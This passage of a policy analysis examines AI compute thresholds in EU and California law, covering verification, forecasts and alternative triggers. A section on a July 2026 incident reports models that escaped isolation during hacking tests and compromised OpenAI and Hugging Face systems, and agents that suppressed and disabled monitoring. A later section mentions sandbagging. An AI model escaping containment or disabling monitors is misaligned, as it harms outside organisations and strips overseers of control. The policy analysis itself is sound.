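DeepSeek's R1 allows a rare check on an outside estimate of training compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute budget. DeepSeek later reported that this stage cost only about a twentieth as much as V3, so the estimate was probably several times too high.

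The study also suggests using benchmark scores to check reported compute, and investigating models that score unusually well for the amount reported. This would produce many false alarms. Mertens and colleagues found wide differences in efficiency, so a surprisingly good score is more likely to reflect better methods than hidden compute.

Parameter count is much easier to check if the weights are public. Anyone can download the files and count the parameters, and the published design shows how many are active. But the files don't show how many tokens the developer trained on. An outsider can confirm DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameter count but has to trust the company's token count, which the estimate of training compute depends on.

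Outsiders can only estimate a closed model's parameter count. One possible method is to test how many obscure facts the model recalls and infer its size from the trend between recall and parameter count in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. An error of five percentage points in the expected score would change the estimate by a factor of about two. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for the parameter count.

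Effective-complexity measures require much more access. Calculating them takes the weights, enough hardware to run the model many times, a chosen dataset, and agreed values for settings such as the cut-off z or the inverse temperature. For an open model, independent researchers could repeat the calculation if the law fixed the data and settings. For a closed model, the developer would have to do it or let an inspector work with the weights. Because the weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets, such an inspection would expose far more than a check on chip-hours.

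### Cloud records, chips and hidden sites

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips use. These records could show that a developer had understated its chip-hours. They give only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

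European regulators would also have trouble getting the records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, who suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the developers' figures. This confirmation is weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

Chips could in principle record how many operations they perform. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them through the chip's firmware. There is no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Another proposal is for developers to save copies of the weights during training, so that inspectors can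 rerun selected stretches and check that the results match. This could show that a particular computation produced the model, but the methods are still immature. Inspectors can already visit data centres, though not continuously or at every site.

All of these checks require the regulator to know where to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would reach 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in about a month and 10^26 in under ten months. A somewhat smaller site, which satellites might miss, could therefore also exceed the European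 threshold.

Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from 2024, warned that developers could divide a run into pieces small enough to avoid any rule that applies to single data centres. The revoked American order set a reporting limit for clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Four linked sites with 30,000 H100s each would have individually stayed below that limit, but together they could perform 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40% utilisation. The developer must still report the run's total compute, but no single site's records would show it.

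Slow connections between sites limit how well training across several sites works. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These projects are probably far below the European threshold. Large companies that link several of their own data centres could reach it much more easily, but regulators already know who they are.

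### When each number becomes available

Compute has an advantage over most alternatives because developers decide how much of it to buy before they train a model. Erben and colleagues describe a typical schedule for this, which they partly inferred because companies disclose little about their planning.

| Time | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months before training | Maximum compute available, approximate parameter count |
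| 1 to 3 months before | Design of the model, amount of training data |
| 2 to 6 weeks before | Better compute estimate from small trial runs |
| Up to 2 weeks before | Final plan and committed chips |
| End of training, usually 2 to 6 months after it starts | Actual compute |

Parameter count is available at least as early as planned compute. Capability tests and effective-complexity measures need a trained model, so a regulator can't use them to decide in advance which training runs to watch.

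The Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross 10^25 FLOP. This gives the regulator most of the training period to prepare its tests. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) goes further and suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners the expected dates, compute and capability level of a frontier run before it starts.

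A provider that wants to contest its classification at this stage can submit forecasts of benchmark results. These are much less certain than forecasts of compute, because the provider controls how many chips it uses but can only predict what the model will learn.

Early compute forecasts are also becoming less complete. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its law. Developers may now decide how much compute to use for synthetic data and reinforcement learning only after seeing how the base model performs. If a developer plans 8 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and expects to add between 1 and 3 × 10^24 afterwards, it can't yet know whether the model will cross the European threshold.

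## How compute thresholds have worked in practice since 2023

The record of compute thresholds is short. The American executive order was in force for fifteen months. The European duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations began in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026. There has been little enforcement, and there is no comparison group, because a handful of companies train nearly all the leading models and several of these laws cover the same companies. Most of these companies had also published safety policies before any law required it, so nobody can tell whether the thresholds have made any model safer. It is easier to check which models the thresholds have covered and whether anyone has corrected the thresholds.

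### How many models are above the thresholds

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first public model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI data showing four models above that level by the end of 2023, 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Six of these had come out in the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, the total would reach about 90 by the end of 2026.

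Models took longer to reach the 10^26 threshold. The 2024 model with the most training compute in Epoch's database was GPT-4o, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but by April 2025 two public models were above 10^26. By these estimates, President Trump revoked the executive order before any model above its threshold had been released to the public. The developers of those two models probably started training them while the order still applied, so they may have had to report their plans. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to exceed the threshold soon.

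All of these counts are outside estimates, and Epoch has to infer the training compute of many models. The EU's AI Act offers a better basis for counting, because providers know their own totals and must notify the Commission when they expect a model to cross 10^25 FLOP. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

Kumar and Manning forecast how the numbers would grow. The table gives their median for each year, with the 90% interval in brackets. The first two columns are running totals, and the third counts only that year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest model so far.

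| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The rough figure of 90 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 is higher than the median but well inside the interval. Epoch AI forecasts roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026.

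About 23 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The forecast's median estimates are 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore offset about two years of growth in the number of covered models, after which the regulator would have to raise it again to keep the number steady.

### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning start from the total computation available for AI and divide it among models of different sizes. The training compute in Epoch's database grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. Romeo Dean forecast slower growth for the AI 2027 scenario. He expected the world's stock of suitable computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the share used for AI to grow 1.5-fold, or about 3.4-fold overall. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight as the historical one, a weighting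 they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold growth a year.

The paper then assumes that developers will spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.

In each year from 2017 to 2023, the models in each tenfold band of training compute together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below, so the top band used about 90% of the total. In 2023, all released models in the database used 1.35 × 10^26 operations, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. The top band, from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25, therefore accounts for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the average model in that band used 1.5 × 10^25, the band contains about eight models.

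The method also needs the size of the largest run to place the bands in future years. Kumar and Manning assumed that this run would usually take between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. A lower share means more models near the top, since the maximum number of developers who can train at that scale rises from two at 50% to twenty at 5%.

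When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the 90% intervals contained every count they checked. They had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this supports the forecast less strongly than they claim in calling it considerable evidence. The 2024 result is a better test because they left that year out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, compared with Epoch's count of 24, although they had supplied the actual size of the largest model.

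Epoch's database leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low. The error should be small at 10^25, because models that cost more than $1 million to train qualify for inclusion and a run of that size costs at least ten times as much. The difference between the number of models in the forecast and the number a law covers is larger. The forecast includes Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe, and image and video models that may not count as general-purpose. It leaves out models that one company trained and another modified. It also counts models, while California's heaviest duties fall on developers. A developer with ten covered models needs only one safety framework.

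Kumar and Manning warn that governments could have too few staff to enforce the rules, or that the rules could burden too many developers. They suggest either lighter duties for less risky models or a narrower scope. Their forecast was partly a response to the AI Diffusion Framework, a late Biden administration export rule that used 10^26 to define "controlled models". The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, but the forecast also applies to state laws that use the same threshold.

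### A threshold relative to the largest model

The last column of the table describes an alternative that Kumar and Manning call a "frontier-connected" threshold. A regulator would look up the most compute anyone had used to train a model. For the next three months, say, the duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that amount. If the highest amount were 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

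This definition covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A narrower one, limited to models with at least about a third of the largest model's compute, covers six to eight, and a wider one, set at about a thirtieth, covers 20 to 24. By comparison, the medians imply 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, and 34 above 10^26 FLOP.

The steady number looks like a finding, but it follows mostly from the assumptions. Let s be the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and let f be the size of the average model in the top band as a fraction of the largest. The top band takes 90% of the compute, so

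number of models in the band ≈ 0.9 / (s × f)

Total compute cancels out of the formula, so growth in compute can't change the number of models covered. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, f is about 0.39. A share s of 16%, the midpoint of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, then gives about 14 models. Kumar and Manning drew s from the same range every year, so their count stayed nearly the same. The formula gives 46 models for a share of 5% and about five for a share of 50%. A relative threshold would therefore cover many more models if more companies began to train at the largest scale.

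The historical counts give the idea some independent support. The number of models with at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. This number varied widely but didn't grow with compute, while the number of models above 10^24 FLOP rose from none to 19.

A more serious objection is that the threshold would rise with the largest training runs even if the danger didn't. Those runs have grown about fivefold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a dangerous ability that required exactly the threshold amount of compute one year would require one-fifteenth of the threshold the next. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative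 to the frontier.

How much a model's capability relative to other models matters probably depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. Relative position matters more for computer security, since defenders with a stronger model may find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker one can use them, although many organisations are slow to install fixes.

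A relative threshold would also be harder to administer. The regulator would need to know how much compute the world's largest training run used, and the leading developers no longer publish that figure. One company could raise the threshold for everyone else by training a single very large model. Developers also decide how much compute to buy up to a year before training, and a threshold updated every three months could change four times in between.

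### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Most early commentary on California's law predicted that its threshold would cover more and more companies. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) described the yearly review of definitions as a response to "scope creep", as cheaper computing carried more models past 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment also saw the opposite danger, that developers would train more capable and riskier models with less compute than the threshold. It gave the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were below 10^26. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found these models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that weakness in safeguards is little evidence of how much harm the models could do.

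A much stronger example appeared in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who co-wrote Kaplan's 2020 paper on scaling laws, stated that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic is one of the companies legislators most clearly had in mind, and Claude models were among the highest scorers on Epoch's capability index in 2026.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method. Without totals, outsiders can't tell whether the statement covers Claude Fable 5.1, which was two points below the top score on Epoch's index in September, or mainly smaller and cheaper models in the same family. Without the method, they can't tell which operations were counted. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is above the threshold under California's method, which counts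 both, but below it if the developer counts only pre-training.

If the statement is correct by the statutory count, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them or report incidents that involve only them. It would still be a frontier developer, and need a safety framework, if it had trained or begun to train at least one model above 10^26. This may change little in practice, because Anthropic was already publishing safety reports on its major models before the law existed. But the law would then depend on voluntary reports for some of the best models, which is not what legislators intended.

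The European threshold probably handles these models better. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is exempt in California but presumed to have systemic risk in Europe. In 2024, the leading models were expected to pass both thresholds, so the tenfold difference seemed to affect only when they would be covered. It now appears to affect whether some of them are covered at all.

The statement casts doubt on an assumption behind many such forecasts, that the companies with the most capable models will keep releasing models trained with close to the most compute. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 could still be correct, because other developers could release them.

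### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known failure of California's law concerned an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was internally testing its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

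OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This threshold is a level of harm. The compute threshold is a separate condition that helps determine which models count as frontier models, and the duty to report applies only to incidents involving those models. Either condition could in principle have excluded the hack.

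The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

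The hack is not known to have injured anyone, which rules out the first and third kinds. The known harm was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), which rules out the second. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models in the everyday sense, but that alone is not enough under the statute.

The fourth kind comes closest to covering the hack, because OpenAI's models did get round the company's controls. But OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that a test of hacking ability was designed to elicit this sort of conduct. The state could reply that the test was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but it would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So the definition of harm alone is enough to explain why the state did not treat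 the hack as reportable.

There is no public evidence that the compute threshold also excluded the incident, but outsiders can't rule this out because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved. A comparison with SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, points to the definition of harm as the reason. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, with an added cost condition. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted autonomously without a user's request. The Hugging Face hack would probably have met that definition if the models were large and expensive enough, so the two bills would have treated it differently despite sharing a compute threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original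 one.

A later discovery might better fit SB 53's fourth kind of incident. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were in ordinary use rather than in a test designed to elicit such behaviour, but the developer or the state would still have to judge how much the behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe.

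SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, describe timely reporting of critical safety incidents as "essential" for informing the authorities about emerging risks. In this case the authorities depended on a voluntary announcement. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he argued that the company's practices were a public nuisance and its promises about safety deceptive. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train a model. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

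### Proposals after the incident

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such request from a major AI company. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would cover some near misses as well as successful attacks. It would have covered the Hugging Face hack, provided the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

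The request did not seek to change that condition, and McCandlish's statement shows why it matters. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. If the Claude models involved were among those trained with less than 10^26 operations, even the amended law would not have required Anthropic to report the escapes. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. A new definition of harm would close the reporting gap for the largest models but not for capable models just below the threshold.

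Newsom asked a panel of four experts to recommend changes, and the state published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a model to be shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

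These proposals are consistent with the view that the definition of harm was what failed in July. None of the main recommendations in the governor's summary is a new compute threshold. Standards for "all AI companies" could make the threshold less important, since every company would have some duties whatever its models' size. Legislators would still have to decide which duties are too expensive for small developers, and would probably need a threshold for that.

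One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Existing thresholds leave most of this out. The European rules, for example, exclude failed experiments from a model's total, although running thousands of experiments with AI researchers may be more dangerous than one long training run. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a related idea, a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to research and development. A regulator would then have to measure how a company uses all its chips, which is harder than counting the operations used to train one model.

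The report also recommends making independent oversight mandatory and letting the state license the auditors. According to the California Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' objections. The new recommendations also ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, because a company that chooses its own auditor can pressure that auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

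Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the Legislature from that month to put the recommendations into law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### Attempts to revise the numbers

California's first official review of the 10^26 threshold is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the entry for it in the state's register of agency reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed. The review will have to address the possibility that the threshold may be missing leading models, although commentators had expected it to cover too many.

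*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, identifies which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Developers disclose how they manage risk, the government checks the disclosures, and legislators use the results. The law's scope therefore affects both who has duties and how much legislators learn. If a capable model falls below the threshold, the state misses information that could have shown the threshold was too high. The report also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

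Correcting California's definition will be slow because it requires a new law. A bill that the California Legislature passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. If efficiency keeps improving three- to tenfold a year, a new model might by then need only a third to a tenth as much compute to match one trained at the end of 2026. New York and Illinois have written California's definition into their own statutes, so their legislatures would have to act separately.

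The federal dispute is over lowering the threshold. Anthropic has proposed a national threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on behalf of smaller firms. Kumar and Manning estimate medians of 77 models above 10^25 operations and 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, so the lower threshold would cover about three times as many.

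How far a threshold would affect small companies depends on how it defines "large". Training with 10^25 operations cost roughly $10 million to $17 million at 2024 prices, which a well-funded startup can afford, so a threshold in compute alone would reach some of the firms that concern Sacks. A revenue condition like California's $500 million would exempt most startups, however much compute they used. The objection would then mainly concern where legislators might set the revenue condition later, or startups that belong to larger groups, because California counts the revenue of affiliates. But a new company can raise enough money to train a dangerous model before it has much revenue, and it would be exempt too.

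Anthropic's proposal would also bring many of its own models back within the threshold, if McCandlish's statement is right. A company might welcome this for reasons other than safety, because a large developer that already publishes safety reports has less to lose from a rule requiring its rivals to publish them too.

Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November 2026. The bill would set a federal minimum for AI rules and add the risk from AI that improves itself to the catastrophic risks it covers. They consider quick federal legislation unlikely and expect the states to act first.

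The European Commission has not yet decided whether to change the 10^25 threshold. It must keep the threshold current as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, but the first could be a reason to raise it and the second a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would cut the median forecast of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, and a small regulator could examine 24 models much more closely. If Anthropic's count resembles the Commission's, the change would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released that year, and the Commission would then have to designate them one at a time.

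## Expert comparisons of compute, capability and developer-based triggers

People who argue about raising or lowering a threshold assume that compute is the right thing to measure, but experts disagree about that too. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds no scientific consensus and describes three positions. Some researchers think compute thresholds work if governments design them well. Some would avoid them because they consider compute a poor proxy for risk, and others would use compute only alongside more direct measures of risk. These positions overlap. The main defenders of compute don't want it to decide which safeguards a model needs, and Hooker, one of its sharpest critics, would accept it as one part of an index. The two sides mostly disagree about how a regulator should choose which models to examine.

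### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light duties, while burdensome and lasting duties need a more precise one. In their scheme, compute triggers notification, testing and risk assessment. It can also trigger a few precautions, such as strong security for the weights, if the developer may drop them once tests show that the model is harmless. Capability tests then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler think a regulator needs both compute and capability thresholds, so they consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better.

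*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes the same division of work. It suggests that models with downloadable weights may need a lower compute threshold, because other people can train them further and the developer can't withdraw them. It also notes that, even without a threshold, a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that a developer should have foreseen some harm.

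Compute is also unusually easy to observe. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a compute threshold is tied directly to hardware, so governments could coordinate it with rules on computing infrastructure. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), scaling up pre-training takes so many scarce chips and so much energy that regulators could track which companies are doing it, and scaling laws give a rough forecast of the result. Tracking and forecasting both become harder as developers get more of their gains from post-training and inference.

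Heim and Koessler's ratings cover more measures than any law uses. These are some of the ones that bear on the choice of trigger.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Correlation with cost | How often the threshold needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium |
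| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Medium | High |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium to high | Low |

Parameter count is as easy to measure as compute but tracks risk and cost less closely. Heim and Koessler also consider it largely redundant because, for a given design and the best split of compute between parameters and data, the amount of compute determines the number of parameters. Developers often depart from that split, but usually to make a model cheaper to run, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

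Their advice to count only pre-training compute suits current AI development less well. They argued in 2024 that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, and both European and Californian law include that compute in the total.

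### Hooker's moving threshold and risk index

Hooker argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities whose distribution barely changes. Doctors can use the same cut-off for low birth weight for decades, but the relationship between compute and performance shifts every year, so a fixed compute threshold will soon be set at the wrong level. Regulators also can't use compute to distinguish a model with safety training from an otherwise identical model without it.

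Governments already use thresholds that adjust automatically. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, a line that rises with incomes. Hooker proposes that regulators likewise examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked on an index of several measures. The index would include tests for the particular dangers that concern a government, and regulators could rank specialised models separately from general ones. Some current models would always be covered, which would give new government safety institutes regular work and help them build expertise.

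A percentile threshold fixes the share of models a regulator examines, so the number it examines rises with the total. If developers release 300 models in a year, the top 5% is 15 models. If every fine-tuned version counts as a model, the more than 80,000 versions of Llama that existed by the end of 2024 would increase the size of the top 5% by more than 4,000. A developer also can't know before training where its model will rank. The regulator could solve this by using last year's models to set this year's cut-off, but the cut-off would then always be a year behind.

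The index can also hide a specialised danger, because it averages scores across abilities. A model that scored 0.9 on biology, 0.1 on hacking and 0.4 on general ability would average 0.47 and rank below one that scored 0.5 on all three, although it would be much more dangerous in biology. Ranking models by their highest score on any dangerous ability would avoid this.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their criticism is fair for the European Union, where a provider can contest its classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But calling compute a first filter doesn't answer Hooker's main worry, that the filter will miss dangerous models.

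### Ball's dilemma and developer-based triggers

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that regulators can't solve the problems with a compute threshold by adjusting it. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups. If the regulator raises the threshold to spare them, it misses small models that have become as capable as the large ones it originally targeted. Ball accepted compute as a reasonable stopgap for the 2023 executive order, whose basic purpose was to get a few large companies to talk to the government.

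Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma but think it may be less severe than it looks. A threshold needs to fall as fast as efficiency improves only if a given ability stays equally dangerous. It could fall more slowly, or even rise, if defenders use the same models to fix software flaws or society gets better at handling attacks. Defences against hacking could improve in this way, but there is less reason to expect it for biological weapons, where better defences may depend on slow work such as making vaccines.

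Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead. Their sample trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates as a whole because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

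Some of the risks they describe have little to do with any single model's size. A foreign government might steal a company's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might also have one model that is good at acting autonomously and a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, and the two could be dangerous together. Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing ones. Instead, the company could report regularly on dangerous abilities in any model it is training, storing or using.

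Counting compute may also get harder as developers automate their research. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should count as covered, and whether the answer changes if people contributed to the discovery. A spending trigger makes the question irrelevant for the largest companies.

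An obvious way to avoid a spending trigger is to divide the research among several companies. But courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers, such a scheme would be easy to notice. Developer-based triggers therefore look harder to evade than compute thresholds, which a developer can stay under through ordinary engineering.

Their claim that a spending trigger would need less updating is weaker. At Clark's 2024 estimate of $104 million for 10^26 operations, a company with a $1 billion budget could spend a tenth of it on one training run and almost reach California's threshold. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years and efficiency triples every year, a dollar buys about 17 times as much effective compute after two years. A company just under the trigger could then do what would have cost about $17 billion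 two years earlier. The trigger may keep identifying the biggest companies, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger.

It would also cover a phone maker that spends $1.2 billion on mediocre models and miss a small company with an excellent one. The first mistake wastes some effort, but the second could be serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. They would still want special rules for the leading companies.

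They also discuss a compromise in which a company that trains one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties covering all its risky activities. California's law, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold, comes fairly close to this. A condition based on research spending would also cover well-funded start-ups whose revenue falls below that threshold.

### Capability tests

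The Center for Data Innovation objects that under a compute threshold, models with identical abilities can face different rules. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write and regularly update a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14409 already uses a similar approach in its classified cyber test, but the test covers one ability and applies only to a voluntary scheme.

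A capability-based trigger would measure the abilities the law is meant to address, but test results come too late for a developer to know whether it must protect the weights from theft during training. Testing saved versions of the model during training would help, although its abilities may change a good deal afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that there is no standard method for testing capabilities, that outsiders need much more access to check a test result than to check compute, and that thorough testing is expensive for small developers.

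The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who try 60 times have a 55% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one. A legal test would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how much fine-tuning the testers do first, and even then a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

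Developers might deliberately make a model do badly on a known test, and Heim and Koessler warn that a deceptive model might do so by itself. Researchers call this "sandbagging". Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. Failing to look would be especially damaging now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these models.

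### Triggers based on reach or use

Triggers could also be based on the number of users. European law treats reach as a reason to designate a model, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. More users mean more chances of accidents and misuse, so the number is useful for deciding how closely to monitor a released model.

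But the number of users comes too late to be a first filter. A model has no users until its developer releases it, and before then thieves can steal it or, as the Hugging Face incident showed, it can cause harm during internal testing. Users are also hard to count when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

Laws can instead regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending. Heim and Koessler favour this for discrimination, which depends mainly on how an organisation uses a model and can happen with a very small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such laws can apply much more widely than intended. They think a Texas bill, HB 1709, could require an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Laws on use are also less suited to a model that learned during training to deceive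 people, because users can do little about it.

### A combined rule and four test cases

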